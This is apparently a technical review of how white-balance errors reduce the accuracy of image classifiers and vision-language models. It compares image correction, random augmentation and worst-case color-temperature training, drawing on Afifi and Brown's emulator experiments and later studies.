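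The last difficulty is that the emulator may be less accurate on photographs from cameras outside its data. No one seems to have measured this, but the cast-removal method, which has the same structure, has been tested on such photographs. *Perception-Inspired Color Space Design for Photo White Balance Editing* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that method's mean Delta E 2000 error as 3.58 on the part of the dataset that shares its cameras with the examples, 5.60 on a second part from an Olympus camera and four phones, and 5.68 on a separate collection, Cube+. The error of a neural network from 2020 rose less between the first and second parts, from 3.77 to 4.90. Scenes and picture styles also differ between these sets, so the camera may not account for the whole increase.

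The errors of the nearest-neighbor method are also very uneven. On Cube+, its mean squared error was 195, but three quarters of the images had an error below about 118, so a minority of bad failures evidently pulls up the mean. The weighting formula could explain some of these failures. If the two nearest images lie at distances of 0.1 and 0.2, they share the weight almost equally, 56% to 44%. If they lie at 1.0 and 1.1, the split is 84% to 16%. The result therefore depends more on a single stored example as the photograph gets farther from all of them, and the formula does not reject matches that are too distant.

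Even a good match gives the photograph some of the look of another camera. Afifi, Price and colleagues interpret their blended matrix as a mapping to the output of a "meta-camera" composed from the most similar examples. The emulator likewise applies the color changes of the cameras in its data to a phone picture, in one of two Adobe styles. Half of its versions change the style along with the white balance, because the correct examples are all in Adobe Standard. Its perturbation set therefore includes a little variation in color rendering, though far less than a classifier would encounter across real cameras.

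## How much accuracy classifiers lose to wrong white balance

### The argument from discarded photographs

Afifi and Brown argue that people discard photographs with strong color casts, so the web collections used to train networks contain few of them. If they are right, white-balance errors cause a distribution shift. Researchers have measured the mistakes that networks make on such photographs, but they have not measured how many badly balanced photographs people delete or how many remain in collections such as ImageNet.

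Afifi and Brown describe the good white balance of web collections as an unacknowledged assumption. They also allow that it may be partly wrong, since one of the remedies they test is meant for training sets that already contain badly balanced pictures.

The assumption is plausible for strong, unwanted casts, such as the blue of a daylight scene rendered with tungsten gains. It is less plausible for mild casts, because of the deliberate biases that Zhao and colleagues describe and because photographers like warm sunsets. A network trained on web photographs has therefore probably seen many slightly orange pictures and few very blue ones.

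Afifi and Brown's supplementary materials provide a little indirect evidence. They show raw photographs rendered with the wrong white balance but not otherwise edited, which a network designed to detect recolored pictures classified as recolored. This may be because strong color casts were rare among the ordinary photographs the network had learned from, but a few examples from one network cannot establish that.

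A strong color cast destroys information, because bright values clip and the weakened channel keeps fewer distinct levels. A network might therefore do worse on such pictures however many it had seen in training. So even if casts are rare in training data, their rarity may not explain all the mistakes. One way to separate the two explanations is to train on images with casts and measure how much of the accuracy loss disappears, as the next section does.

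### Losses on emulated images

Afifi and Brown's largest test uses ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs. They left out 899 grayscale pictures and used the white-balance emulator to make ten versions of each of the other 49,101, for a total of 491,010 images. They tested six networks that other researchers had trained on the original ImageNet photographs. The table gives the change in top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network ranks the correct class first.

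| Network | Change in top-1 accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | −11.2 |
| VGG-16 | −10.4 |
| VGG-19 | −10.2 |
| GoogLeNet | −10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | −11.1 |
| ResNet-101 | −10.9 |

The six networks lose similar amounts of accuracy despite their differences in depth and quality. AlexNet loses 11.2 points and ResNet-101 loses 10.9, though AlexNet loses a larger share of its correct answers because it is the least accurate of the six on the original photographs. The similar losses suggest that the cause may lie in the training photographs, which all six networks share, but they also share the test images and any faults of the emulator.

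Each figure is an average over ten very different versions of each photograph. An ordinary daylight photograph has four clearly blue versions and six that are close to correct or slightly orange. If accuracy fell by 3 points on each of those six, it would have to fall by 23 points on each of the four blue ones for the average loss to be 11 points. Afifi and Brown do not break the loss down by setting, so the real split is unknown.

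Some of the loss may come from the emulator's errors or from changes in picture style, which half of the versions include, rather than from white balance. The 5500 K version of a daylight photograph in the Adobe Standard style would be a useful control. It should look almost the same as the original, so any loss on it would come mostly from the emulator.

Afifi and Brown also tested networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32×32-pixel pictures with 10 and 100 classes. They trained SmallNet, a small network, from scratch on CIFAR-10, and adapted AlexNet to each set. They used the emulator to expand each test set from 10,000 pictures to 100,000. The networks in the table were trained without color augmentation or corrected images. The last two rows come from the separate test set of re-rendered raw photographs.

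| Network and test | Reference accuracy | With wrong settings | Loss in points | Loss as a share of reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNet, CIFAR-10, emulated | 79.9% | 65.5% | 14.4 | 18% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, emulated | 93.3% | 79.7% | 13.6 | 15% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100, emulated | 76.8% | 52.6% | 24.2 | 32% |
| SmallNet, rendered from raw | 46.7% | 40.4% | 6.3 | 13% |
| AlexNet, rendered from raw | 79.2% | 73.4% | 5.8 | 7% |

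Accuracy falls most on CIFAR-100. Its classes include apples, oranges, pears and several kinds of flower, and color is one of the few things that distinguish an orange from an apple in a picture 32 pixels wide. A network with 100 classes also tends to have a smaller margin between its top two scores, so a smaller disturbance can change its prediction.

Semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, lost less accuracy. Across 20,000 emulated images, pixel accuracy fell by 2.4 points for DilatedNet and 2.6 points for RefineNet.

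All of these figures are average-case accuracies. AlexNet's 79.7% on emulated CIFAR-10 images is consistent with a worst-case accuracy anywhere from zero to 79.7%.

### Why the raw-rendered losses are smaller

AlexNet lost 13.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with emulated color casts but only 5.8 on the 15,098 crops rendered from 518 raw files. The two tests differ in much more than how the casts were made, so these results don't show that the emulator more than doubles the true loss.

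The raw files come from photography collections and look little like CIFAR thumbnails. SmallNet's accuracy drops from 79.9% to 46.7% between the two reference sets, before any white-balance error is added. This lower starting accuracy limits the possible loss, since a color cast cannot cause a mistake on a picture that the network already gets wrong. As a share of reference accuracy, SmallNet's two losses are fairly close, at 18% and 13%, but AlexNet's still differ by a factor of two.

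The references also differ. The CIFAR reference is the original test set, with whatever color casts it contains, while the reference for the raw files is a rendering with automatic white balance, from which Afifi and Brown removed visible failures by hand. They describe this removal only for the reference set. If they kept the discarded scenes in the set with wrong settings, the two sets would contain slightly different scenes, and part of the gap would reflect that difference.

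The same five settings also produce different casts in different collections, because the average cast depends on each collection's mix of lights. The emulator may do worse on CIFAR than on full-size photographs, because it selects neighbors based on the colors of only 1,024 pixels.

The raw-rendered test uses only 518 photographs. If these were independent, an accuracy of 79% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The standard error of the accuracy loss is probably smaller, because most scenes appear on both sides of the comparison, but a half-point difference between SmallNet and AlexNet is still too small to be meaningful.

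One could measure how much the emulator exaggerates by running it on the automatically balanced versions of these 518 photographs and comparing the results with the real renderings. Without that comparison, the loss of about 6 points is the better evidence that realistic casts reduce accuracy, though the ImageNet loss better supports the claim that the harm extends beyond ten classes. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the effect on an arbitrary classifier.

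### Newer models

The newest of the six ImageNet networks dates from 2015. Much current work uses vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them jointly, or encoders like CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. Vision-language models combine such an encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate white balance and report how much accuracy any of these models loses to it, though several come close.

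Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, applied mild white-balance shifts to the pictures in physics questions and tested two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They wanted to repair changed answers, so for each picture they drew random variants until they had one that changed the model's answer and one that did not. They gave up after 15 draws without a change, or after 50 draws in total. Scores on the resulting groups cannot be converted into an accuracy loss, because the selection ensures that an unmodified model fails on every picture in the "changed" group and on none in the other.

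The search's success rate is more informative. It found a pair in 49% of attempts for Qwen and 63% for Gemma. Mild changes can therefore alter many answers if one tries several, but these figures combine white balance with exposure changes and repeated JPEG compression. A changed answer is also not necessarily a new mistake, because it is compared with the model's original answer, which may have been wrong. Jung and colleagues also report change rates for two commercial models, 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, but those are for exposure.

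The size of their white-balance shift is also hard to interpret. They give it as 1,000 to 3,000 K, apparently measured from the original color temperature. From 6,500 K, a 1,000 K increase is a barely visible change of 21 mired, while a 3,000 K decrease is a change of 132 mired, which produces a strong cast.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured accuracy directly, but for cruder changes than white-balance errors. It tested nine vision-language models on 869 questions from MMBench, a general multiple-choice test about pictures. Average accuracy on the original pictures was about 88%. Converting the pictures to grayscale lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average, as did swapping the color channels. By comparison, a mild "glass blur", which displaces pixels locally, lowered it by 8.1 points, and turning the pictures upside down lowered it by 10.3. On MMMU-Pro, a harder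 test of specialist knowledge, grayscale lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and channel swapping did not lower it.

Swapping channels changes colors more than any ordinary white-balance error, so a loss of 3.2 points suggests that color casts would lower these models' accuracy on general questions only slightly. But many such questions do not depend on color, and some do not depend on the picture. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures, MMBench accuracy fell by 46.7 points, but the models still answered about two fifths of the questions correctly. Choosing among a few written options is also easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

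Results can be very different when color distinguishes the classes. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) describes a test with fruit in unusual colors, using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The model had not been trained on these fruit classes and worked only from their names. Its accuracy was 81.0% on the standard test set and 51.3% on the color variants. For a yellow eggplant, its predictions shifted toward yellow things such as lemons. However, these variants change the object's own color, whereas a white-balance error also tints the background. A model could in principle use the tint of a white plate to infer the eggplant's true color.

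*ColorBench* (2025) includes a robustness test for vision-language models that alters the hues of 493 source pictures, either in one part or throughout. Changing only the hue leaves gray pixels gray, because they have no saturation. A white-balance error tints white and gray objects, and that tint is its most obvious sign, so good results on this test would not show that a model can cope with color casts.

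Lighting tests also cannot replace white-balance tests, because a change in lighting can add shadows and highlights, which a white-balance error does not. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) identifies natural changes in illumination as a gap in the evaluation of vision-language models and proposes an attack that searches for lighting that harms their performance.

The 10- or 11-point loss therefore should not be applied to a current model. The grayscale and channel-swap results suggest a smaller loss on general questions, but the fruit test suggests a large one where classes differ mainly in color. Training matters too, since the kind of jitter used to train Zini and colleagues' self-supervised networks greatly changed how much they depended on color. Repeating Afifi and Brown's ImageNet test on a vision transformer and a CLIP encoder would need no new data, since their emulator is public.

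### How large automatic white-balance errors are

The tests above apply a wrong white-balance setting to every photograph, so they do not measure how often cameras make such errors. Most of the evidence on that comes from research on light estimation.

The standard measure is angular error, the angle between the true color of the light, $\boldsymbol{\ell}$, and the camera's estimate, $\hat{\boldsymbol{\ell}}$:

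$$e = \arccos\left(\frac{\hat{\boldsymbol{\ell}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell}}{\|\hat{\boldsymbol{\ell}}\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\ell}\|}\right).$$

The angle between two vectors doesn't depend on their lengths, which is appropriate because a brighter light of the same color needs the same white balance. In the earlier example, a white patch in daylight had raw values of (0.20, 0.40, 0.30). The tungsten gains of 1.25, 1 and 2.4 are correct for light proportional to (0.80, 1, 0.42). The angle between these two vectors is about 19 degrees, which is the camera's error if it mistakes this daylight for tungsten.

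In a 2025 study of white balance on phones, Afifi and colleagues compared about 40 versions of light estimators on 400 test photographs from a Samsung S24 Ultra. The table shows the errors of six of them, in degrees, relative to neutral white balance from a color chart. "Worst quarter" is the mean error over the 100 photographs with the largest errors. FFCC and C5 estimate the light from color histograms, while C4 is a larger network that works on the picture itself.

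| Estimator | Mean | Median | Worst quarter | Worst 5% | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-world | 6.23 | 6.01 | 12.43 | 18.05 | 28.09 |
| C5, trained on other cameras | 3.22 | 2.51 | 6.97 | 10.54 | 16.38 |
| FFCC | 2.62 | 1.46 | 6.89 | 16.59 | 48.97 |
| C4 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 4.64 | 9.08 | 21.55 |
| C5, trained on this camera too | 1.91 | 1.24 | 4.57 | 8.43 | 17.22 |
| Afifi and colleagues' network, with noise data | 1.84 | 1.24 | 4.41 | 9.17 | 35.42 |

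The errors are very uneven across photographs. The network in the last row had a mean error of 1.84 degrees overall and 4.41 degrees in the worst quarter, so its mean error on the other 300 photographs was just under 1 degree. On Simple Cube++, a collection from single-lens reflex cameras, a version of the same design had a mean error of 1.01 degrees overall and 2.68 degrees in the worst quarter.

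We can compare these errors with the five emulated settings by extending the daylight scene example. For black-body lights, the logarithms of the red-to-green and blue-to-green ratios change roughly in proportion to mired, so we can estimate the angle for each setting by interpolating between the two lights in the example. If the true light is 5500 K daylight, the 5500, 6500, 7500, 3800 and 2850 K settings produce errors of about 0, 3.3, 5.8, 9.5 and 19 degrees. Other sensors would give somewhat different angles.

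These five errors average 7.6 degrees, about four times the mean error of the best estimators and closer to gray-world's 6.2 degrees than to the mean error of any learned estimator in the table. The mean for the worst quarter, 4.4 degrees, falls between the errors for the 6500 and 7500 K settings, the mild ones. Larger errors are rare. The worst-5% mean and the largest error in the last row imply that at most 16 of the 400 photographs had an error of 9.5 degrees or more, and at most 8 had one of 19 degrees or more.

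This comparison covers only the size of an error, not its direction. A classifier might react differently to a 5-degree error toward green than to a 5-degree error toward blue, and the emulator produces errors toward blue but not toward green.

The 400 photographs are also not a random sample of what people photograph. Afifi and colleagues deliberately included sunsets, night scenes and colored LEDs, so the errors are probably larger than in everyday use. However, errors also come from sources other than automatic estimation. A photographer who leaves the camera on its tungsten preset and walks outdoors gets the full 19-degree error in every picture, though no one seems to have measured how often that happens. Mixed lighting adds further color casts.

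Some departures from neutral are deliberate. Zhao and colleagues compared C5's neutral estimates with the white balance that a Samsung S25 Ultra applied. The average difference was 2.8 degrees for the wide camera, 3.9 for the telephoto and 4.2 for the longest lens. These differences include C5's errors as well as Samsung's deliberate choices, but they are larger than the mean error of a good estimator trained for its camera. Intended white balance may therefore cause as much color variation in a classifier's inputs as white-balance failures do.

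### From an average over settings to the loss in use

Let $L(e_k)$ be the accuracy lost when every photograph has the white-balance error $e_k$. A test with $K$ fixed settings gives them equal weight, while the expected loss in use weights each error by $p_k$, the share of photographs in which it occurs:

$$\text{test average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(e_k), \qquad \text{expected loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,L(e_k).$$

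The two would agree if all the errors were equally common, but they are not. The next table shows how much this can matter. Its losses and shares in use are invented. The losses average about 10 points, as in the ImageNet test. The shares in use match the mean error and the worst-quarter error of the best estimator above, if the 75% of photographs in the top row have an average error of just under 1 degree.

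| Emulated setting in daylight | Angular error | Invented loss in points | Share of test images | Share of photographs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5500 K | 0° in the test, about 1° in use | 0 | 20% | 75% |
| 6500 K | 3.3° | 2 | 20% | 19% |
| 7500 K | 5.8° | 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 3800 K | 9.5° | 14 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 2850 K | 19° | 30 | 20% | 0.5% |
| **Average loss** | | | **10.2** | **0.9** |

The same classifier loses 10.2 points of accuracy in the test and 0.9 in use. The ratio depends on the invented numbers, especially the assumption that a 1-degree error doesn't reduce accuracy. If such an error reduced accuracy by half a point, the expected loss in use would be about 1.3 points. But any classifier that tolerates small errors and fails on large ones will lose much less accuracy in ordinary use than in a test made up largely of large errors.

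The formula also leaves out the relationship between white-balance errors and what is in the picture. Gray-world, for example, gives the wrong white balance for a field of rapeseed, where a classifier may rely on the yellow. The expected loss will be higher than the table suggests if errors are concentrated on classes that depend on color, and lower if they mostly affect night scenes that the classifier already gets wrong. An accurate figure would require labeled photographs with the white balance that real cameras gave them, including the failures that Afifi and Brown removed from their reference set.

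An average over all users can also hide a serious problem for one of them. A camera fixed above a conveyor belt under colored LEDs may make the same large white-balance error in every picture. Its owner needs to know the accuracy loss at that error, which could be far above both averages in the table.

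## Training on random white-balance errors, or correcting the image first

One can remove a color cast from a photograph before classifying it, or train the classifier on photographs with color casts. Afifi and Brown compared three remedies based on these two ideas.

The simplest is to correct the white balance of every test image and leave the classifier alone. This assumes that the classifier learned from well-balanced photographs, so that a corrected picture resembles its training data. If some training photographs have casts too, one can correct both the training and the test images, which means retraining. The last remedy is augmentation. The test images stay as they are, and the white-balance emulator adds ten altered versions of each photograph to the training set. Training then minimizes the average loss over all versions,

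$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\, L\big(f_\theta(x_{i,k}),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_{i,0}$ is the original photograph and $K = 10$. Worst-case training would take a maximum over renderings where this formula takes a mean.

### Why gray-world does poorly on finished photographs

To correct the images, Afifi and Brown used the nearest-neighbor method for removing color casts that Afifi and colleagues published in 2019. It stores data from 62,535 pictures and corrects a 12-megapixel photograph in about 1.3 seconds on a processor. The emulator adapts this method.

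Gray-world correction would be much simpler, but Afifi and Brown found it inadequate on finished photographs. They show pictures of dogs with color casts that AlexNet misclassified both before and after the correction.

Gray-world's errors could come from its estimate of the color of the light or from its rescaling of the channels. Afifi and colleagues tested the rescaling alone by taking the color of the light from a gray patch in the scene. Even then, rescaling left larger errors than the nearest-neighbor method. Its mean Delta E 2000 error was 4.69, compared with 3.58, on cameras that also supplied the stored pictures, and 8.53, compared with 5.60, on other cameras. Undoing a standard gamma curve before rescaling reduced its errors only slightly, to 4.59 and 8.15.

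A later method in Afifi's thesis suggests that the guess is the smaller problem. It starts from a gray-world estimate of the cast, $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$, and converts it to the usual channel multipliers, $\boldsymbol{\ell} = (\gamma_G/\gamma_R,\; 1,\; \gamma_G/\gamma_B)$. Instead of applying these to the picture, it uses them to calculate a nonlinear correction:

$$\mathbf{m} = \mathbf{H}_j\,\boldsymbol{\ell}.$$

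Here $\mathbf{m}$ contains the 33 entries of a 3×11 color matrix, and $\mathbf{H}_j$ is a 33×3 matrix fitted in advance to one of 50 groups of training pictures with similar color casts. Afifi reports results comparable to those of the nearest-neighbor method, with 0.04 megabytes of stored data instead of about 25. The gray-world average is evidently good enough to select a correction, as long as the correction is nonlinear.

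The nearest-neighbor method also fails, mostly on pictures with strong color casts and many saturated colors. In one example from Afifi and colleagues, its error was 18.8, compared with 14.5 for rescaling.

### How the comparison worked

Afifi and Brown trained SmallNet and AlexNet on five versions of the CIFAR training sets. One contained the original photographs, and another contained the same photographs after correction. The other three contained the originals plus ten altered versions of each, made with RGB jitter in one set, HSV jitter in another and the emulator in the third.

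RGB jitter added a random number to each color channel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these settings suggest, a channel at 0.5 would drop to 0 in 37% of draws and reach the maximum in another 9%. HSV jitter shifted the hue by a random amount and multiplied saturation and value (brightness) by random factors with a mean of 0.7. Afifi and Brown tried several settings for both kinds of jitter and kept the ones that gave the best results.

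Every network trained for about 29,000 iterations, regardless of the size of its training set. Afifi's thesis gives a batch size of 512, so each network trained on nearly 15 million pictures, equivalent to about 297 passes through the 50,000 original photographs. Adding ten extra versions of each photograph makes a set of 550,000 pictures, and a network trained on this set used each picture, including the original, about 27 times. It still trained on each scene about 297 times, as often as a network given only the originals, so longer training cannot explain any gain. The fixed number of iterations may also hold back the augmented networks, and Afifi and Brown acknowledge that they did not exploit the full potential of the extra pictures.

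### Results on emulated color casts

The table gives accuracy on the original test photographs and on the ten emulated versions of each.

| Training set | SmallNet, CIFAR-10: original | emulated | AlexNet, CIFAR-10: original | emulated | AlexNet, CIFAR-100: original | emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 65.5% | 93.3% | 79.7% | 76.8% | 52.6% |
| Corrected photographs | 80.1% | 68.3% | 93.2% | 81.1% | 75.7% | 54.3% |
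| Originals + HSV jitter | 80.1% | 74.7% | 92.3% | 86.4% | 72.2% | 61.3% |
| Originals + RGB jitter | 78.0% | 76.5% | 92.2% | 87.2% | 72.3% | 64.5% |
| Originals + emulated errors | 80.9% | 78.6% | 92.6% | 88.9% | 73.5% | 67.0% |

Training on emulated errors gave the best accuracy on emulated casts in all three cases. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 88.9%. But any strong color variation during training gives most of the benefit. RGB jitter raised AlexNet's accuracy to 87.2%, which is 82% of the gain from emulated errors, and the share was similar for SmallNet (84%) and for CIFAR-100 (83%).

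HSV jitter leaves gray pixels gray, so it never turns a white wall blue. Networks trained with it still got 60% to 73% of the emulator's gain, probably because they learned to rely less on color in general.

Unfamiliar casts explain most of the loss in accuracy, since training on casts would help little if destroyed information were the main cause. This training reduced the gap between original and emulated pictures from 14.4 points to 2.3 for SmallNet, from 13.6 to 3.7 for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and from 24.2 to 6.5 on CIFAR-100, though part of the narrowing on CIFAR-100 comes from lower accuracy on the original pictures.

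Training with emulated errors lowered AlexNet's accuracy on the original photographs by 0.7 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.3 for CIFAR-100, where color separates more of the classes. RGB jitter lowered it by 1.1 and 4.5 points. SmallNet gained 1.0 point from the emulator, perhaps because a small network trained from scratch benefits from any extra variety.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how common casts are. Suppose that a share $q$ of a classifier's pictures resembles the emulated set and the rest resembles the original test set. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, augmentation raises overall accuracy only if

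$$14.4\,q > 3.3\,(1-q), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > 0.19.$$

On CIFAR-10 the threshold is about 7%. In the previous section's phone test, at most 4% of photographs had errors as large as a 3800 K setting produces in daylight. The comparison is rough because the emulated set includes mild casts too. Still, this kind of training could lower the overall accuracy of a classifier that mostly receives pictures from cameras with good automatic white balance. Ten out of every eleven training pictures here were altered, so altering fewer might reduce the drop in accuracy.

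These are again average-case figures, so the augmented AlexNet's worst-case accuracy on emulated CIFAR-10 pictures could be anywhere from zero to 88.9%.

### The same-generator objection

The same emulator made both the test images and the extra images in the best-performing training set. A network could therefore learn the emulator's peculiarities, such as its two Adobe styles and its smooth color functions, and score well without becoming equally robust to real errors. Afifi and Brown concede that this is less than optimal, but they trust the emulator enough to treat its images as representative of real ones.

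Afifi's thesis contains evidence for the objection. In its segmentation experiments, networks trained with RGB or HSV jitter did better than the others on test images altered with the same kinds of jitter, while the network trained on emulated white-balance errors did better on images with white-balance casts. Zini and colleagues' test of Planckian Jitter has the same weakness, because its simulated lights resemble the training augmentation.

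The test on crops from 518 re-rendered raw photographs does not use the emulator. The next table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks on these crops, including after Afifi and Brown corrected the badly balanced ones with the nearest-neighbor method.

| Training set | SmallNet: automatic white balance | wrong settings | wrong, then corrected | AlexNet: automatic white balance | wrong settings | wrong, then corrected |
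|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 46.7% | 40.4% | 46.1% | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| Corrected photographs | 49.6% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Originals + HSV jitter | 47.7% | 46.2% | 48.1% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| Originals + RGB jitter | 47.4% | 47.5% | 47.0% | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| Originals + emulated errors | 49.4% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

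Augmentation works on these pictures too. Training with emulated errors raised AlexNet's accuracy at wrong white-balance settings from 73.4% to 78.8% and narrowed its gap to the well-balanced reference from 5.8 points to 1.1. It also eliminated SmallNet's gap.

The emulator's advantage over plain jitter is much less certain. AlexNet reached 77.9% with RGB jitter, so the emulator led by 0.9 points, compared with 2.1 points for SmallNet. A lead of 0.9 points is about 136 of the 15,098 crops, or roughly the number taken from five of the 518 photographs. Afifi and Brown report one accuracy for each network and no variation over repeated training runs, so chance could account for a lead of this size.

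The lead also does not seem to be specific to color casts. On the same photographs with automatic white balance, the network trained on emulated errors beat the one trained with RGB jitter by 0.8 points for AlexNet and 2.0 for SmallNet, almost exactly its leads at wrong settings. The emulator may harm recognition in general less than jitter does. On emulated CIFAR pictures, however, AlexNet's lead was 1.3 points larger than on the originals, in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An extra lead on emulated pictures but not on real renderings is what one would expect if the same-generator objection is right, although the two tests also use very different photographs.

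The raw test is not fully independent either. Adobe Camera Raw rendered both the test images and the images used to train the emulator, so a network trained on emulated errors was indirectly trained on this converter's output. The test therefore covers white-balance errors but not an unfamiliar ISP.

Realism seems to matter more for segmentation. Afifi and Brown trained SegNet, a segmentation network, on the same five kinds of training set, using photographs from the ADE20K collection. On emulated casts, training with the emulator raised pixel accuracy from 55.7% to 58.1%, while HSV jitter lowered it to 53.6% and RGB jitter to 53.4%. On intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, both kinds of jitter helped slightly, but less than the emulator. Realism may matter more here because sky, grass and walls have few distinctive shapes, so a network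 that learns to ignore color loses much of what identifies them. The objection that the same emulator generated both the training and test casts applies here too, but not to the network trained on corrected photographs, which reached 57.9% without having seen any emulated casts.

### Choosing between correction and augmentation

On the raw photographs, correcting only the test images recovered 3.8 of the 5.8 points that AlexNet had lost and 5.7 of SmallNet's 6.3. Correcting the training images as well brought AlexNet to 78.4% accuracy and SmallNet to 49.2%, compared with 78.8% and 49.6% for augmentation without correction. On a test of this size, the 0.4-point gap is too small to show which method is better. Combining the two, by correcting the test images given to the augmented networks, lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 0.1 points and SmallNet's by 1.2.

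The two methods differ more in practicality than in accuracy. Correction can protect a classifier that its user cannot retrain, such as a commercial model, and users can turn it off for pictures that do not need it. Augmentation does not slow the classifier after training, but it can make training require much more computation. Afifi and Brown considered it impractical for ImageNet, where making ten versions of each picture would have increased the training set from about one million images to ten million.

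Correction also introduces its own errors. It has to work from a finished photograph, and it does worse on cameras that aren't represented in its examples, as the Delta E figures show. It could neutralize a cast that belongs in the picture, such as the orange of a sunset. Afifi and Brown expect the method to leave well-balanced photographs nearly unchanged, but they report no accuracy for corrected versions of their automatically balanced pictures. The harm that correction does to good photographs is therefore unknown, although the harm from augmentation is known at least for CIFAR.

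*WB LUTs* (2024) summarizes work on two weaknesses of correction models. The first is that a model may produce different results from several renderings of one scene, so some of the color variation still reaches the classifier. Li and colleagues therefore built a model from features that change little with color temperature. The second is difficulty with cameras outside the training data. In separate work, they used a few example pictures to adapt a correction model to such cameras. Better correction methods could change the comparison with augmentation, since Afifi and Brown tested only the 2019 method.

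Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models*, compared augmentation directly with a more recent correction network and found that one clearly performed better than the other. They studied lighting estimation rather than classification. Their models take one indoor photograph and predict the light arriving from every direction, so that an augmented-reality program can add virtual objects with matching light. For the tests, they photographed 78 scenes with a 360-degree camera at each of its ten white-balance settings. The camera's own ISP processed these pictures, so their color casts are more realistic than emulated ones.

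Zhang and colleagues trained a baseline model and several variants. For augmentation, they recolored training examples to match one of eleven standard lights, chosen at random, or left them unchanged. This made color errors worse than the baseline's, as did adding a loss term that penalized wrong colors. Passing only the test images through a white-balance network gave the best results, better than using the network in both training and testing. The errors of the baseline and augmented models grew as the white-balance setting moved farther from automatic, while those of the models with correction stayed more stable. The paper presents these results as plots without exact figures. Correction at test time also helped three published lighting models, though the improvement was less noticeable for two of them.

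This result says little about classifiers, because the two tasks require opposite responses to a color cast. A bluer photograph should make a lighting model predict bluer light, but it should not change the label of a dog. The correction strategy handles this by removing the cast, running the model, and then putting the cast back. For the last step, it fits a 3×3 matrix $\mathbf{C}$ that turns the corrected photograph $\mathbf{I}'$ back into the original $\mathbf{I}$, and applies it to the predicted light:

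$$\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{I}' \approx \mathbf{I}, \qquad \mathbf{L} = \mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{L}'.$$

Here $\mathbf{L}'$ is the prediction from the corrected photograph and $\mathbf{L}$ is the final result. The model does not have to account for the color cast. With augmentation, it has to learn how each change in the input should alter the output, which is harder than learning to ignore the change. The baseline was also a generative adversarial network, a type that Zhang and colleagues describe as unstable in training, so another design might have gained more from augmentation.

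### Medical and agricultural images

Yeung and Cheng (2022) applied realistic white-balance augmentation to medical image classification. In *Artificial intelligence significantly improves the diagnostic accuracy of deep myxoid soft tissue*, they trained two networks to distinguish five kinds of soft-tissue tumor in microscope pictures. They added five versions of each picture with different color balance to make the networks less sensitive to wrong camera settings and to the color of the microscope's lamp. The method they describe closely matches Afifi and Brown's emulator, except that it uses five versions instead of ten.

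EfficientNet B3 reached 97% accuracy and DenseNet-121 reached 93.8% on 7,238 pictures from a second hospital. Both had exceeded 99% on validation pictures from the hospital that supplied the training data. The remaining drop of about 3 to 6 points could come from differences in tissue preparation and staining as well as from color balance. Yeung and Cheng compare the two networks with each other and with five pathologists, but not with networks trained without the extra color versions, so their results do not show how much the augmentation helped. They also name a single camera model, a Nikon attached to the microscope, for slides from both hospitals, so good accuracy at the second hospital is not evidence of robustness to a new camera.

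In agriculture, *UAV-based RGB and multispectral mango leaf disease detection* uses both methods on drone pictures, because sunlight changes in strength and angle during a flight. It first adjusts the pictures' white balance, since small differences in color can distinguish a diseased leaf from a healthy one. Training then applies ordinary color jitter, with small random changes in hue, saturation and exposure. Every detector in the comparison, from YOLOv5 to YOLOv10, gets the same augmentation, so differences between them don't measure its effect.

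## Searching for the most harmful color temperature and training against it

Random augmentation trains a network on whichever white-balance errors chance provides. A search can instead find the error that does the most harm for each photograph. Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the photograph $x$ rendered at white-balance setting $\theta$, and let $\Theta$ be the range of settings that the search may use. (The network's weights, which an earlier formula called $\theta$, are $w$ from here on.) For a photograph with the correct label $y$, the most harmful setting is

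$$\theta^*(x,y) = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; L\big(f_w(T_\theta(x)),\, y\big).$$

In the simplest case, $\theta$ is one number, the color temperature in mired. A second number can add a green or magenta tint, but the search then needs raw files or channel scaling, because the white-balance emulator cannot render such tints.

Worst-case training places this search inside the usual minimization:

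$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; L\big(f_w(T_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

The search has to run again at every training step, because a different setting may become the most harmful one as the weights change.

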